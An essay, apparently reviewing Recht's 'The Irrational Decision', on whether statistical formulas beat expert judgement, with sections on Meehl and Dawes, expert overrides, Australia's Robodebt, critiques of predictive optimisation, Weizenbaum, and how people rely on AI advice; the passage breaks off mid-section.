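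In the 1990s, Grove and Meehl found 136 studies that tested formulas against experts, making 617 comparisons on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. They counted a difference as decisive only if it was about as large as the gap between being right 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The formula won by that margin in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of this analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar split across 48 predictions. Recht reports that 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured the experts.

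In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout draw a "Golden Rule" from this record, which is that formulas are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more so. One of their examples is a formula that predicted 83 per cent of the variance in auction prices of mature Bordeaux and outperformed expert wine tasters.

Most of the 136 studies gave the experts more information than the formula, and none gave them less. The experts' training and years of experience made little difference. The eight studies in which the experts did better came from no particular field, so Grove and Meehl could not name a type of case in which experts should trust their own forecasts over the formula's. In the 64 studies where the two did about equally well, Grove and Meehl would choose the formula because it usually costs less. This is fair for a sum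 that a clerk can do on a card, but less clearly so for a model that a hospital has to buy, test and keep up to date.

Some of the exceptions come from medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) cites a study in which a specialist made better predictions about critically ill patients than APACHE-II, a score of how ill they were. The specialist had examined the patients and may have noticed things that the score left out. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

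*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that where doctors and diagnostic rules differed, they had probably used different thresholds for calling a result positive. Which did better then depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a simple count of correct answers doesn't account for that.

### How little the weights matter

Many of the formulas that beat experts were crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested how crude a formula could be and still beat them. One of his examples was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon, where the faculty later rated the students on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A regression formula, with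 weights chosen to best fit past students, reached 0.38 on students who weren't in the sample used to fit it. Dawes then put three facts (a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was) on a common scale and added them up, which gave a correlation of 0.48.

He and a colleague, Corrigan, also drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task, fixing only whether each factor counted for or against a person. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes for four of their tasks. The "imitation" is a formula fitted to a judge's own past judgements instead of to the outcomes.

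| Task | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, judged by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by Oregon's committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

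In all four tasks, random weights did better on average than the judges. As long as every factor counts in the right direction, sums with different weights tend to give similar results. For example, if X and Y are unrelated factors, a formula that counts X twice and one that counts Y twice give results with a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that they may need 15 or 20 cases for each factor before they beat equal weights.

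Grove and Meehl's later review found that fitted weights did best overall and that plain sums of raw scores did less well. This may be compatible with Dawes's finding, since he warned against adding raw scores because a test marked out of 800 would far outweigh a grade average that runs from 3 to 4.

Someone still has to choose the factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable, doctors rated separate features of each biopsy and then its overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features modestly predicted survival. The doctors had seen what mattered on the slides but combined it poorly.

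None of these formulas is accurate in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in students' later ratings, and 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent. A dean wrote of the Oregon results, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that 16 per cent is still better than 4, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. The Oregon figures may also understate the committee's accuracy, because they cover only students it had let in, presumably those it rated highly, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The 0.19 figure also comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

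### Noise in expert judgement

Experts are also inconsistent. A doctor may give the same facts more weight on Monday than on Thursday, or judge a patient more leniently after seeing someone much sicker. Psychologists often call this variation noise. The imitations in the table show how much noise can reduce accuracy. An imitation is built only from the judge's own judgements, yet it usually predicts outcomes better than she does because it applies her habits in the same way every time. In one study, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists.

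Dawes knew of only one published case in which experts did better than formulas built to imitate them. In it, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and the formulas 72 per cent. The financial data contained some extreme values, and when another researcher rescaled them, 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80 per cent of the time.

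Random weights did about as well as the formulas that imitated the experts, so the experts' own weighting seems to have added little beyond knowing whether each factor was a good or bad sign. This makes it doubtful that experts follow wise principles and just apply them inconsistently. Dawes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting judgements into three parts: a random part, a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition or skill at spotting patterns. Only the weighted-sum part was related to the outcomes.

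These experiments may not resemble an expert's normal work. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), contrasts them with research in which people judge everyday problems well using simple rules of thumb. He suggests that clinicians may not know which features they rely on, so a study that gives them a list of features may not test what they are good at. He does not claim to have settled the matter. The objection is stronger against an experiment that uses a table of ten test scores than against Burgess's study, in which the psychiatrists were judging real prisoners.

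### Why an average favours the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees on how to keep score. Let x stand for everything the record contains about a patient, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. A forecaster makes a prediction p(x), which can depend on the record but on nothing else, so two patients with identical records get the same prediction. A loss function S(p, y) sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. Over N patients, the average penalty is

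average loss = (1/N) × Σ S(p(x), y),

where the sum runs over all the patients. Now put patients with identical records into groups. Let n(x) be the number of patients in a group and q(x) the share of them who deteriorate. Everyone in the group has the same prediction, so a share q(x) of them incurs the penalty S(p(x), 1) and the rest incur S(p(x), 0). The same average can therefore be written as

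average loss = Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)],

where the sum now runs over the groups. The forecaster can choose a prediction for each group separately, so she does best by making each square bracket as small as possible. Apart from her prediction, the bracket contains only the penalties and q(x). The best prediction for a patient therefore depends on how often patients with the same record deteriorate, and on no other fact about him.

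A common penalty is the squared error, (p − y)². A little algebra turns the bracket into

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty that remains within the group. The term (p − q)² is zero when her prediction, p, equals the group's rate, q, and grows as p moves away from q. The best prediction under squared error is therefore the group's rate.

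The same records can give a different best prediction under another penalty. If 35 of 100 similar patients deteriorate, the best prediction under squared error is 0.35. A hospital might instead score its forecasters by the plain distance between p and y. The average penalty is then 0.455 for predicting 0.35 for everyone but only 0.35 for predicting 0, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report no risk for anyone. The hospital's choice of measure determined the best procedure, which is an example of metrical determinism.

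The proof gives the best possible score in hindsight for anyone who uses only the record, but it does not guarantee that a particular formula comes close. Nobody knows the rates for future patients, so a formula uses past rates as a guess, and an expert who guessed the rates equally well would score the same. The studies are still needed because they show that even crude formulas usually get closer to the best score than experts do.

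### Broken legs and overrides

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows nothing beyond the record. To show what this assumption can miss, Meehl imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The actuarial table has no entry for broken legs, but anyone who knows about this one should put the chance of a cinema visit near zero. A broken-leg case is one where a fact missing from the formula overturns its prediction.

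Meehl accepted that specialists may notice such facts, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they think they have. If a doctor has said "this one is different" about fifty patients, her colleagues can look up what happened to them. If the table would have been right more often than she was, Meehl thought they should disregard her feeling.

A doctor can know more than a formula and still make worse predictions on average. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical records, 35 will deteriorate. A formula that predicts 0.35 for all of them has an average squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The doctor identifies ten patients who are certain to be safe and predicts 0 for each. Among the other 90, the true rate is 35/90, or about 0.389. Her estimates for these patients are right on average, but each is 0.2 too high or too low, in a way unrelated to who deteriorates.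 This noise adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her average squared error on the 90, raising it from about 0.238 to 0.278. Her average over all 100 patients is therefore about 0.25, compared with the formula's 0.2275.

| Who makes the predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The formula, 0.35 for everyone | 0.2275 |
| The doctor, for everyone | 0.250 |
| The doctor for the ten safe patients, the formula's 0.35 for the rest | 0.215 |
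| The doctor for the ten safe patients, the corrected rate of 35/90 for the rest | 0.214 |

The doctor loses more accuracy through random errors on 90 patients than she gains from her insight into the other ten. She would match the formula overall if her estimates strayed by about 0.12 instead of 0.2. But she does best by overriding the formula only for the ten patients she knows something about, since correcting the rate for the others makes almost no difference.

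Her overrides also have to be right nearly every time. If one of the ten patients she marks as safe deteriorates, predicting 0 for all ten is still better than leaving them at 0.35. If two deteriorate, keeping the formula's prediction would have been better. Since she will rarely be certain, her record on past overrides is the best guide to whether she should make the next one.

Few experiments have tested whether experts can limit themselves in this way, and the early results were discouraging. In one described by Dawes and colleagues, participants had to pick the winners of an annual award for the most valuable baseball player. They were told that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70 per cent of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both averaged fewer, and the more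 knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. In an earlier study, experts diagnosing neurosis and psychosis were also less accurate than the rule they had been shown.

Dawes looked for applicants to Oregon whose other strengths might justify an exception to a cut-off based on grades and test scores. Among past applicants, the cut-off would have removed 55 per cent of those the committee had rejected and none of those it had accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some below it who had such strengths. None of them was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because there was always someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This shows that the cut-off saved the committee work without changing its choices, but not that the applicants below it would have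 made poor psychologists, since they were never admitted.

The department later published a formula and the odds of admission at different scores, so that applicants with no chance could save the $25 fee. This let applicants see where they stood, though some people called the practice dehumanising. Shalizi similarly argues that even if risk scores in courts are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, which makes them easier to control democratically and to improve. This advantage disappears if a vendor keeps the formula secret or a hospital does not know its own threshold.

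### Questions that an average cannot settle

Meehl thought clinicians' expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Many readers took him to mean that clinicians should be removed, and he repeated in 1957 and 1986 that he did not want this. "Will this man deteriorate within 24 hours?" has two possible answers, and a hospital can check thousands of past cases, but there is no fixed list of answers to count for "How should this man live with a failing heart?" In the studies, formulas beat experts on questions that researchers had already put into a form a formula can handle, so the results offer little evidence about the work of deciding which question to ask.

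A change in the population weakens the case for the formula but does not necessarily strengthen the case for the expert. Recht notes that if future patients are completely unlike past ones, neither can make good predictions. Often the change is smaller, as when a new drug halves the risk for one group. Meehl's rules allow the statistician to adjust the rate once she hears about the drug. Until then, the formula keeps producing the old rate, while a doctor on the ward may already have noticed that these patients are doing better.

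The result also does not determine what people should aim for, as one of Dawes's favourite examples shows. In 1974 Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them and identified three criteria: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the one in use and less likely to injure people, and the city council adopted it.

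Here calculation worked as its defenders claim, separating a dispute about values from one about ballistics and identifying an option that both sides could accept. But the policymakers supplied the three aims, and the calculation would not have revealed it if they had forgotten one.

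## What a calculated recommendation leaves out

If the Denver policymakers had forgotten an aim, calculations using the three they named would not have revealed it. A calculation can also lack a fact about the case or an option worth considering. Some people would object even to a formula that lacked none of these, because they want to be judged as more than members of a group. Critics often make these four objections together, but each needs a separate test because better data would answer only some of them.

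### Facts that nobody recorded

Meehl's broken-leg case shows that a missing fact can overturn a prediction, but not how often this happens. Some evidence comes from bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 cases in which a magistrate either released a defendant on a personal bond or required money first. For each of 21 magistrates, they found all the simple decision trees that matched the rulings about as well as the best one did. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as how old the defendant is and how many earlier warrants he has. In about 18 per cent of the cases, none of the magistrate's trees gave the actual ruling. This share ranged from 2 to 33 per cent across magistrates.

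The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which made his absence much less worrying. Sometimes the explanation was a detail from the hearing. Two men faced the same charge of family assault, and the database described their offences in the same way. The man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child did not.

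The study is good evidence that court data often lack relevant facts, but the 18 per cent does not measure how often such facts change a ruling. Many case notes contain some striking detail, so someone looking for the reason behind an odd ruling will probably find one. Reading the notes from ordinary cases in the same way would show whether the odd ones differ. The study also covers only what magistrates decided, not what defendants did afterwards, so it does not show that the extra facts led to better decisions.

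### Correct arithmetic from a false premise

Designers may replace a missing fact with an assumption. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm this can do even if every later step is correct. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry's report. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that, for many people, the scheme spread their annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. It treated the difference as a sign of debt.

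Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose for simplicity that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and that someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to only A$200. A calculation using her average income then shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or a debt of A$5,200, although she was entitled to all the money.

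The deduction is valid, because she would owe the A$5,200 if she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. But the premise is false, and the method is especially likely to pick out people for whom it is false. If someone has steady pay and reports it honestly, the average equals the reported income and no debt appears. A gap means the person either misreported their income or earned it unevenly, and averaging cannot show which. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for many people who do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

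The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The Commission's final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

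Robodebt's averaging automated a simple division that a clerk could have done by hand. It involved no machine learning or prediction. Given only the annual total, a more advanced model could not have identified when the woman worked either. Her payslips would have shown this, so the remedy was to get them before claiming a debt.

### Aims that do not fit on one scale

A calculation can be based on all the facts and still have too narrow an aim. One of Recht's examples in *The Irrational Decision* is an early attempt to find the cheapest adequate diet for Americans during the Great Depression. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of the book, reports that the answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht says that nobody would call this a diet,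 and that it is hard to write down all the rules people want.

The analyst can often fix this kind of omission by adding a limit on cabbage or a minimum amount of fruit, then running the calculation again to see how much the price rises. People may discover what they want only when they see an answer they dislike, so a bad first answer can be useful. The risk is greater when nobody looks at the answer before acting on it, or when the people who look won't have to eat the food themselves.

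A recommendation is harder to calculate when people know what they want but disagree about how much of one thing to give up for another. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, gives the example of a town that can afford a playground or a fire station. Suppose the playground would serve 400 families and the fire station would cut the average response time by three minutes. A badly placed fire station would cost the same and cut it by only two, so a calculation can reject it without comparing minutes with families. To choose between the playground and the better fire station, someone has to decide how many families served by a playground are worth as much as one minute of response time. If the answer is 100, the fire station's three minutes are worth 300 families, and the playground is the better choice because it serves 400. If the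 answer is 150, the three minutes are worth 450 families, and the fire station is better.

The calculation is still helpful, because it shows that the choice depends on whether a minute is worth more or less than about 133 families. But the council disagreed about this from the start. As Recht writes in a passage Farrell quotes, "We can't optimize a trade-off". An economist might point out that, in a sense, the council reveals an exchange rate whichever project it builds. But the council can't use that rate to decide how to vote, because it learns the rate only by voting. A councillor may also vote for the playground because the town promised one years ago, a reason that doesn't involve weighing minutes against families.

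Farrell also quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who suggested that city planning might be valuable partly as an activity that residents take part in. If so, having a program produce the same plan overnight would remove some of that value, even though the buildings would be identical.

### When mathematical rationality fits

Recht argues that calculation works extremely well on certain problems but that people have applied it too widely. Kun (2026), a programmer who writes about mathematics, summarises Recht's conditions for using it in a review. The criterion for success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people with a stake in the problem must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough in practice, even if it does not capture everything. The problem must be one that can be stated as optimisation, which means finding the option with the best score.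 People should also keep the power to change the rules when the rules stop serving them.

Microchip design meets these conditions. Engineers simplified the task by building chips from standard parts, and could then use algorithms to search for good layouts. The resulting faster chips could run more demanding algorithms, which helped to design still faster chips. Recht points out that engineers designed chips to be sealed and perfectly controlled, unlike societies, which have people in them. A hospital is somewhere in between. The question "Will this man deteriorate within 24 hours?" nearly meets the conditions, but "Should he go home?" does not if he and the hospital want different things.

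The century of studies comparing formulas with experts covered only questions in a form that suits formulas. Recht argues that this is hard to avoid, because if people could measure why humans do better at something, they could build a machine that outperforms them. However, this also makes it difficult to show that human judgement is any good on other questions, since nobody has a way to measure how well it does.

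The conditions also can't be used to predict exactly what software will be able to do. As Farrell reads the book, the only real way to find out whether machine learning can solve a problem is to build something that solves it. Recht notes that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, yet engineers have made self-driving cars work in more and more places. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee success either. Kun, who works on compilers (programs that translate code for computers to run), says their goals are clear and measurable, but engineers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because full optimisation would take too long.

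Reviewers disagree about how much of this has to do with computers. Cho (2026), in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, praises the book for describing how people call a decision rational while overlooking its impossible objectives and its uncertainty. Kun agrees with much of the argument but concludes that "computing is a sideshow". He thinks the failures Recht describes, such as badly used clinical trials and shallow behavioural economics, are failures of policy that people could have committed with pencil and paper. He says that even one of Recht's examples of success, the programme that matches new American doctors with hospitals, ran without computers until 1997, with staff doing the work by phone in one hectic seven-hour day.

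Robodebt mostly supports Kun's view, since the mistake was in the policy and the arithmetic was simple. But computers can spread a mistake further. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop of computer scientists, lawyers and economists, notes that organisations adopt algorithms to handle more cases than a person could. Software can finish all the files before the first student complains, whereas a clerk who averages incomes by hand may meet several angry students before she has finished a hundred, and can ask her manager whether the rule makes sense.

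### Being judged as more than a member of a group

The same workshop report lists the objection that algorithms "fail to treat people as individuals" separately from the objection that they discriminate. A formula could be equally accurate for every race and both sexes and still penalize a person for what other people did.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a fictional state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a statistical assessment of whether they will have an accident in the next year. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents well there, so a careful sixteen-year-old from a poor district might pass the driving test and still not get a licence.

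More data would only put her in a smaller group. An objection to any use of groups would also apply to experienced human judges, who rely on what they have seen other people do. In Harris County, age was an important predictor of every magistrate's rulings, and whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. A predictor in a fitted model is not necessarily the magistrate's reason, but there is little reason to assume that a hearing in front of a person frees defendants from generalisations.

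A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. A patient usually wants his doctor to use figures from similar patients, because the figures help her choose what is good for him. West Dakota uses figures about other drivers to deny the girl something she wants. It does so partly because of her address, which she cannot easily change, and gives her no explanation she could dispute. She has a reasonable complaint even if the predicted probability is exactly right.

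A minimum age also treats people as a group, and it is cruder than the risk score because it excludes every careful fifteen-year-old. But everyone knows the rule, can plan for it and will eventually meet it. People who demand to be treated as individuals are therefore partly demanding reasons they can answer and conditions they can meet, and a simple public rule may provide these better than a detailed prediction does.

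### Options that never enter the list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that theories of ideal rational choice assume a person has complete information about the available options. In practice, somebody has to write the list of options. The doctor's screen left out the nurse's visit because nobody had put it on the list, and adding it would fix that.

The way people describe a problem can keep an option off the list. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of University of St Andrews notes on Weizenbaum's book, recounts his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral opposition was not enough and proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. If the scientists had compared ways to stop enemy movements, mines might have scored well against bombs, but refusing to help would not have been among the options.

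Prediction tools narrow the options that people consider. If a tool predicts that a defendant will miss his hearing, the court may consider only jail or higher bail, when it could also send him a reminder or pay his bus fare. The prediction does not show which of these would work. The court's choice can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend.

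The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since carrying one does not affect whether it rains. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this, and that they found none in which one could identify the best action without studying its effects.

### The case against predictive optimisation

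The umbrella dispute is part of a broader argument about "predictive optimization", Wang and colleagues' term for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction determines a decision about that person. The researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications and examined eight of the most consequential, in areas such as bail, hiring, lending and child protection. In each of the eight, they report at least partial evidence of seven flaws. These are the gap between predicting and intervening, poor proxies, changed populations, the limits of prediction, unequal performance between groups, weak means of appeal, and people gaming the system.

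The Public Safety Assessment used data from about 300 jurisdictions, but some courts that adopted it had less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in those data. Its thresholds were therefore badly wrong for those courts, and too many people stayed in jail. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a later study found 0.63. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. This would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health, because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

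"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how their systems avoid the flaws. Putting the burden on developers makes sense, because they have the data and the people affected do not. But the paper's eight cases are not a random sample, and some of the evidence is circumstantial. Several of the flaws also affect human judgement, and a flaw is a reason to reject a tool only if the alternative has less of it. A judge, for example, cannot foresee a defendant's life either, and may rely on a worse proxy than rearrest.

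Wang and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that human judgement is costly, noisy and biased, and cite research in which short formulas that people can work out by hand matched machine learning on a range of tasks. Their argument is therefore strongest against an opaque model where a short public rule would predict about as well. It is weaker when a person uses the score as one factor among several, which they acknowledge is less clear-cut. Robodebt falls outside their definition because its hand-written welfare rules involved neither machine learning nor a forecast.

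A field experiment in selective college admissions gives some support to keeping a person in the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found no sign that arbitrary choices between models systematically determined what happened to individual applicants. The paper states that this finding concerns only one possible harm and does not answer the broader argument about legitimacy.

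### Weizenbaum's stronger claim

Recht's *The Irrational Decision* has reminded some readers of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, finds Recht much less impassioned than Weizenbaum and more interested in the limits of technology than in its dangers. Weizenbaum built ELIZA, an early chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s, and was worried that users believed it was intelligent. His main claim does not depend on computers making mistakes.

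In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but says that they "ought not be given such tasks". They might reach the correct answer in some cases, he says, but always on a basis that "no human being should be willing to accept". According to the SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which people can program a computer to do, from choosing, which is a product of judgement.

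John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book harshly and saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what the patient loses. He feared that patients who received therapy from a computer would come to see themselves as objects. He also denied having set any limit to machine intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.

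The fear about patients is a prediction that researchers could test by asking patients how they see themselves after such therapy, but Weizenbaum's reply offers no evidence for it. Someone who cannot find a human therapist may also reasonably prefer a program to nothing. The claim about the basis of a decision is harder to dismiss. A judge who sentences a man estimates his risk of reoffending, but she also speaks for the community in condemning what he did, and she has to answer for the sentence. If a program set the sentence, the number of years might be the same, but nobody would have condemned him or taken responsibility for the punishment.

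Weizenbaum was less successful at saying where to draw the line. Downes, an education researcher, describes two of Weizenbaum's criteria. People should reject projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes thinks this part of the argument is weak, and he is right. People disagree about what is disgusting, and the rule on side effects would have prevented live captions for deaf people. Weizenbaum expected governments to use speech recognition to listen in on people. That was a serious concern, but it is a reason to restrict eavesdropping rather than to give up the technology.

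### Human inconsistency and software that reads

Defenders of formulas have a strong reply to much of this, which is that people are biased and inconsistent. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own rulings 76 per cent of the time but with a colleague's only about 55 per cent, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. They could match cases only on recorded facts, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from unrecorded details like the slammed car door. But such details should lower both figures, so the gap between them probably comes from differences between magistrates. A defendant who wants individual treatment may instead get a ruling that reflects the habits of the magistrate on duty.

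Another reply is that people can inspect an explicit formula and challenge it. Critics of Robodebt could explain its error in a sentence, which they could hardly have done with a complicated model or a caseworker's intuition. Whiteford says he warned about income averaging in 2017. But the scheme continued for about two more years, because seeing the mistake did not give him or the people with debts the power to stop it.

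A more recent reply to the objection about missing facts is that language models can read free text. Older formulas used boxes and codes, so two very different assaults looked the same. A language model could distinguish them by reading the magistrate's notes, or find in a doctor's notes that a patient lives up three flights of stairs. This substantially weakens the objection, but some facts are still unavailable because nobody wrote them down, somebody recorded them wrongly, or they are in another county's files. The Harris County notes are also limited because magistrates wrote them to give reasons for their rulings, so they contain what the magistrate thought supported the decision. A model that had to advise before the ruling would need a record of the hearing itself.

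When a system reads text, it is also harder to defend it on the grounds that people can inspect it. Anyone can check a score with nine factors, but the score has no place for a paragraph about a car door. A language model can process the paragraph, but its explanation may omit what influenced the answer, as the experiments on stated reasons showed. It is therefore hard to give a court one system that uses more of the facts and that a defendant can check line by line.

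The objection about missing options is also weaker for language models, which can suggest a nurse's visit that no form mentions, at least if somebody asks for alternatives. A model may still miss options that its training made unlikely, as with the advice to leave a relationship, and it may not question how the user has described the problem. If the scientists had asked for a better way than bombing to stop enemy movements, a model might well have suggested mines too.

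A model can pick up an aim that was merely unrecorded, such as the old man's wish to be at home, but this does almost nothing to resolve conflicts between aims. A model could read a letter from every resident of the town and describe their disagreement about the playground better than any councillor. It would still need a way to weigh families against minutes, and the residents disagree about that. If the model chose one, the council would have to decide whether to accept it.

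A model that uses the girl's own account of her driving treats her less crudely than one that uses her address. But she still has a narrower claim to individual treatment, because she needs to know why the state turned her down and to have someone who can change the decision if she is right. Weizenbaum's objection also still applies, because he had already granted that the computer might reach the correct answer.

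### Decisions that should have no formula

These arguments suggest better criteria than disgust. One is whether the people affected disagree about the aim and have a fair way to settle it, such as a vote. A formula that decides for them replaces the vote with the opinion of whoever set the weights. The town can use a forecast of response times but should not let software choose between the playground and the fire station. If everyone had agreed beforehand to build whatever saved the most lives for the money, a formula would be a sensible way to carry out the agreement.

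Another criterion is whether it matters who makes the decision, regardless of how good the decision is. Few people would want a program to vote or forgive someone on their behalf, even if it predicted perfectly what they would do. Who decides also matters to some extent in sentencing and in many choices about how to live with an illness, but not in scheduling an operating theatre.

The harm an error could cause matters too, but it is not by itself a reason to reject a formula. Errors in a sepsis alarm can be fatal, but a hospital may still have good reason to use one if it catches cases that staff miss. High stakes are a reason to test the formula and give people a way to challenge it, and a reason not to use one at all if nobody can check the result, undo it or be held responsible for it.

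It is often best to use a formula for only part of a decision. Suppose a system recommends admitting an old man to hospital, but he wants to go home. He might want to know that 35 of 100 patients like him would deteriorate, and his doctor would be wrong to withhold that number because she values judgement. But the recommendation also depends on how other people weighed the harm of an unnecessary admission against the harm of sending home a patient who then deteriorates. Their weighing doesn't justify overruling him if he understands the risk and still wants to go home.

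## How a suggestion changes the choice a person makes

A doctor who admits an elderly patient after reading "35% risk of deterioration: admit" may have changed her mind because of the recommendation, or she may have already planned to admit him. Most experiments distinguish these possibilities by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, 20 of which used this method.

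### How researchers measure reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a doctor sees 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. If she rejects 8 of the right ones and follows 12 of the wrong ones, her under-reliance is 10 per cent and her over-reliance is 60 per cent.

The second figure makes her look gullible, perhaps unfairly. Her first answers may show that in 7 of those 12 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. That leaves 13 cases in which she started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, and she gave up her answer in 5 of them. Raees and Papangelis describe newer measures that count only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. About half of the experiments they reviewed used them.

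Asking for a first answer makes the doctor think about the case before she looks at the screen. On a busy ward she might look at the screen first, so these experiments may understate how much people depend on advice at work.

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

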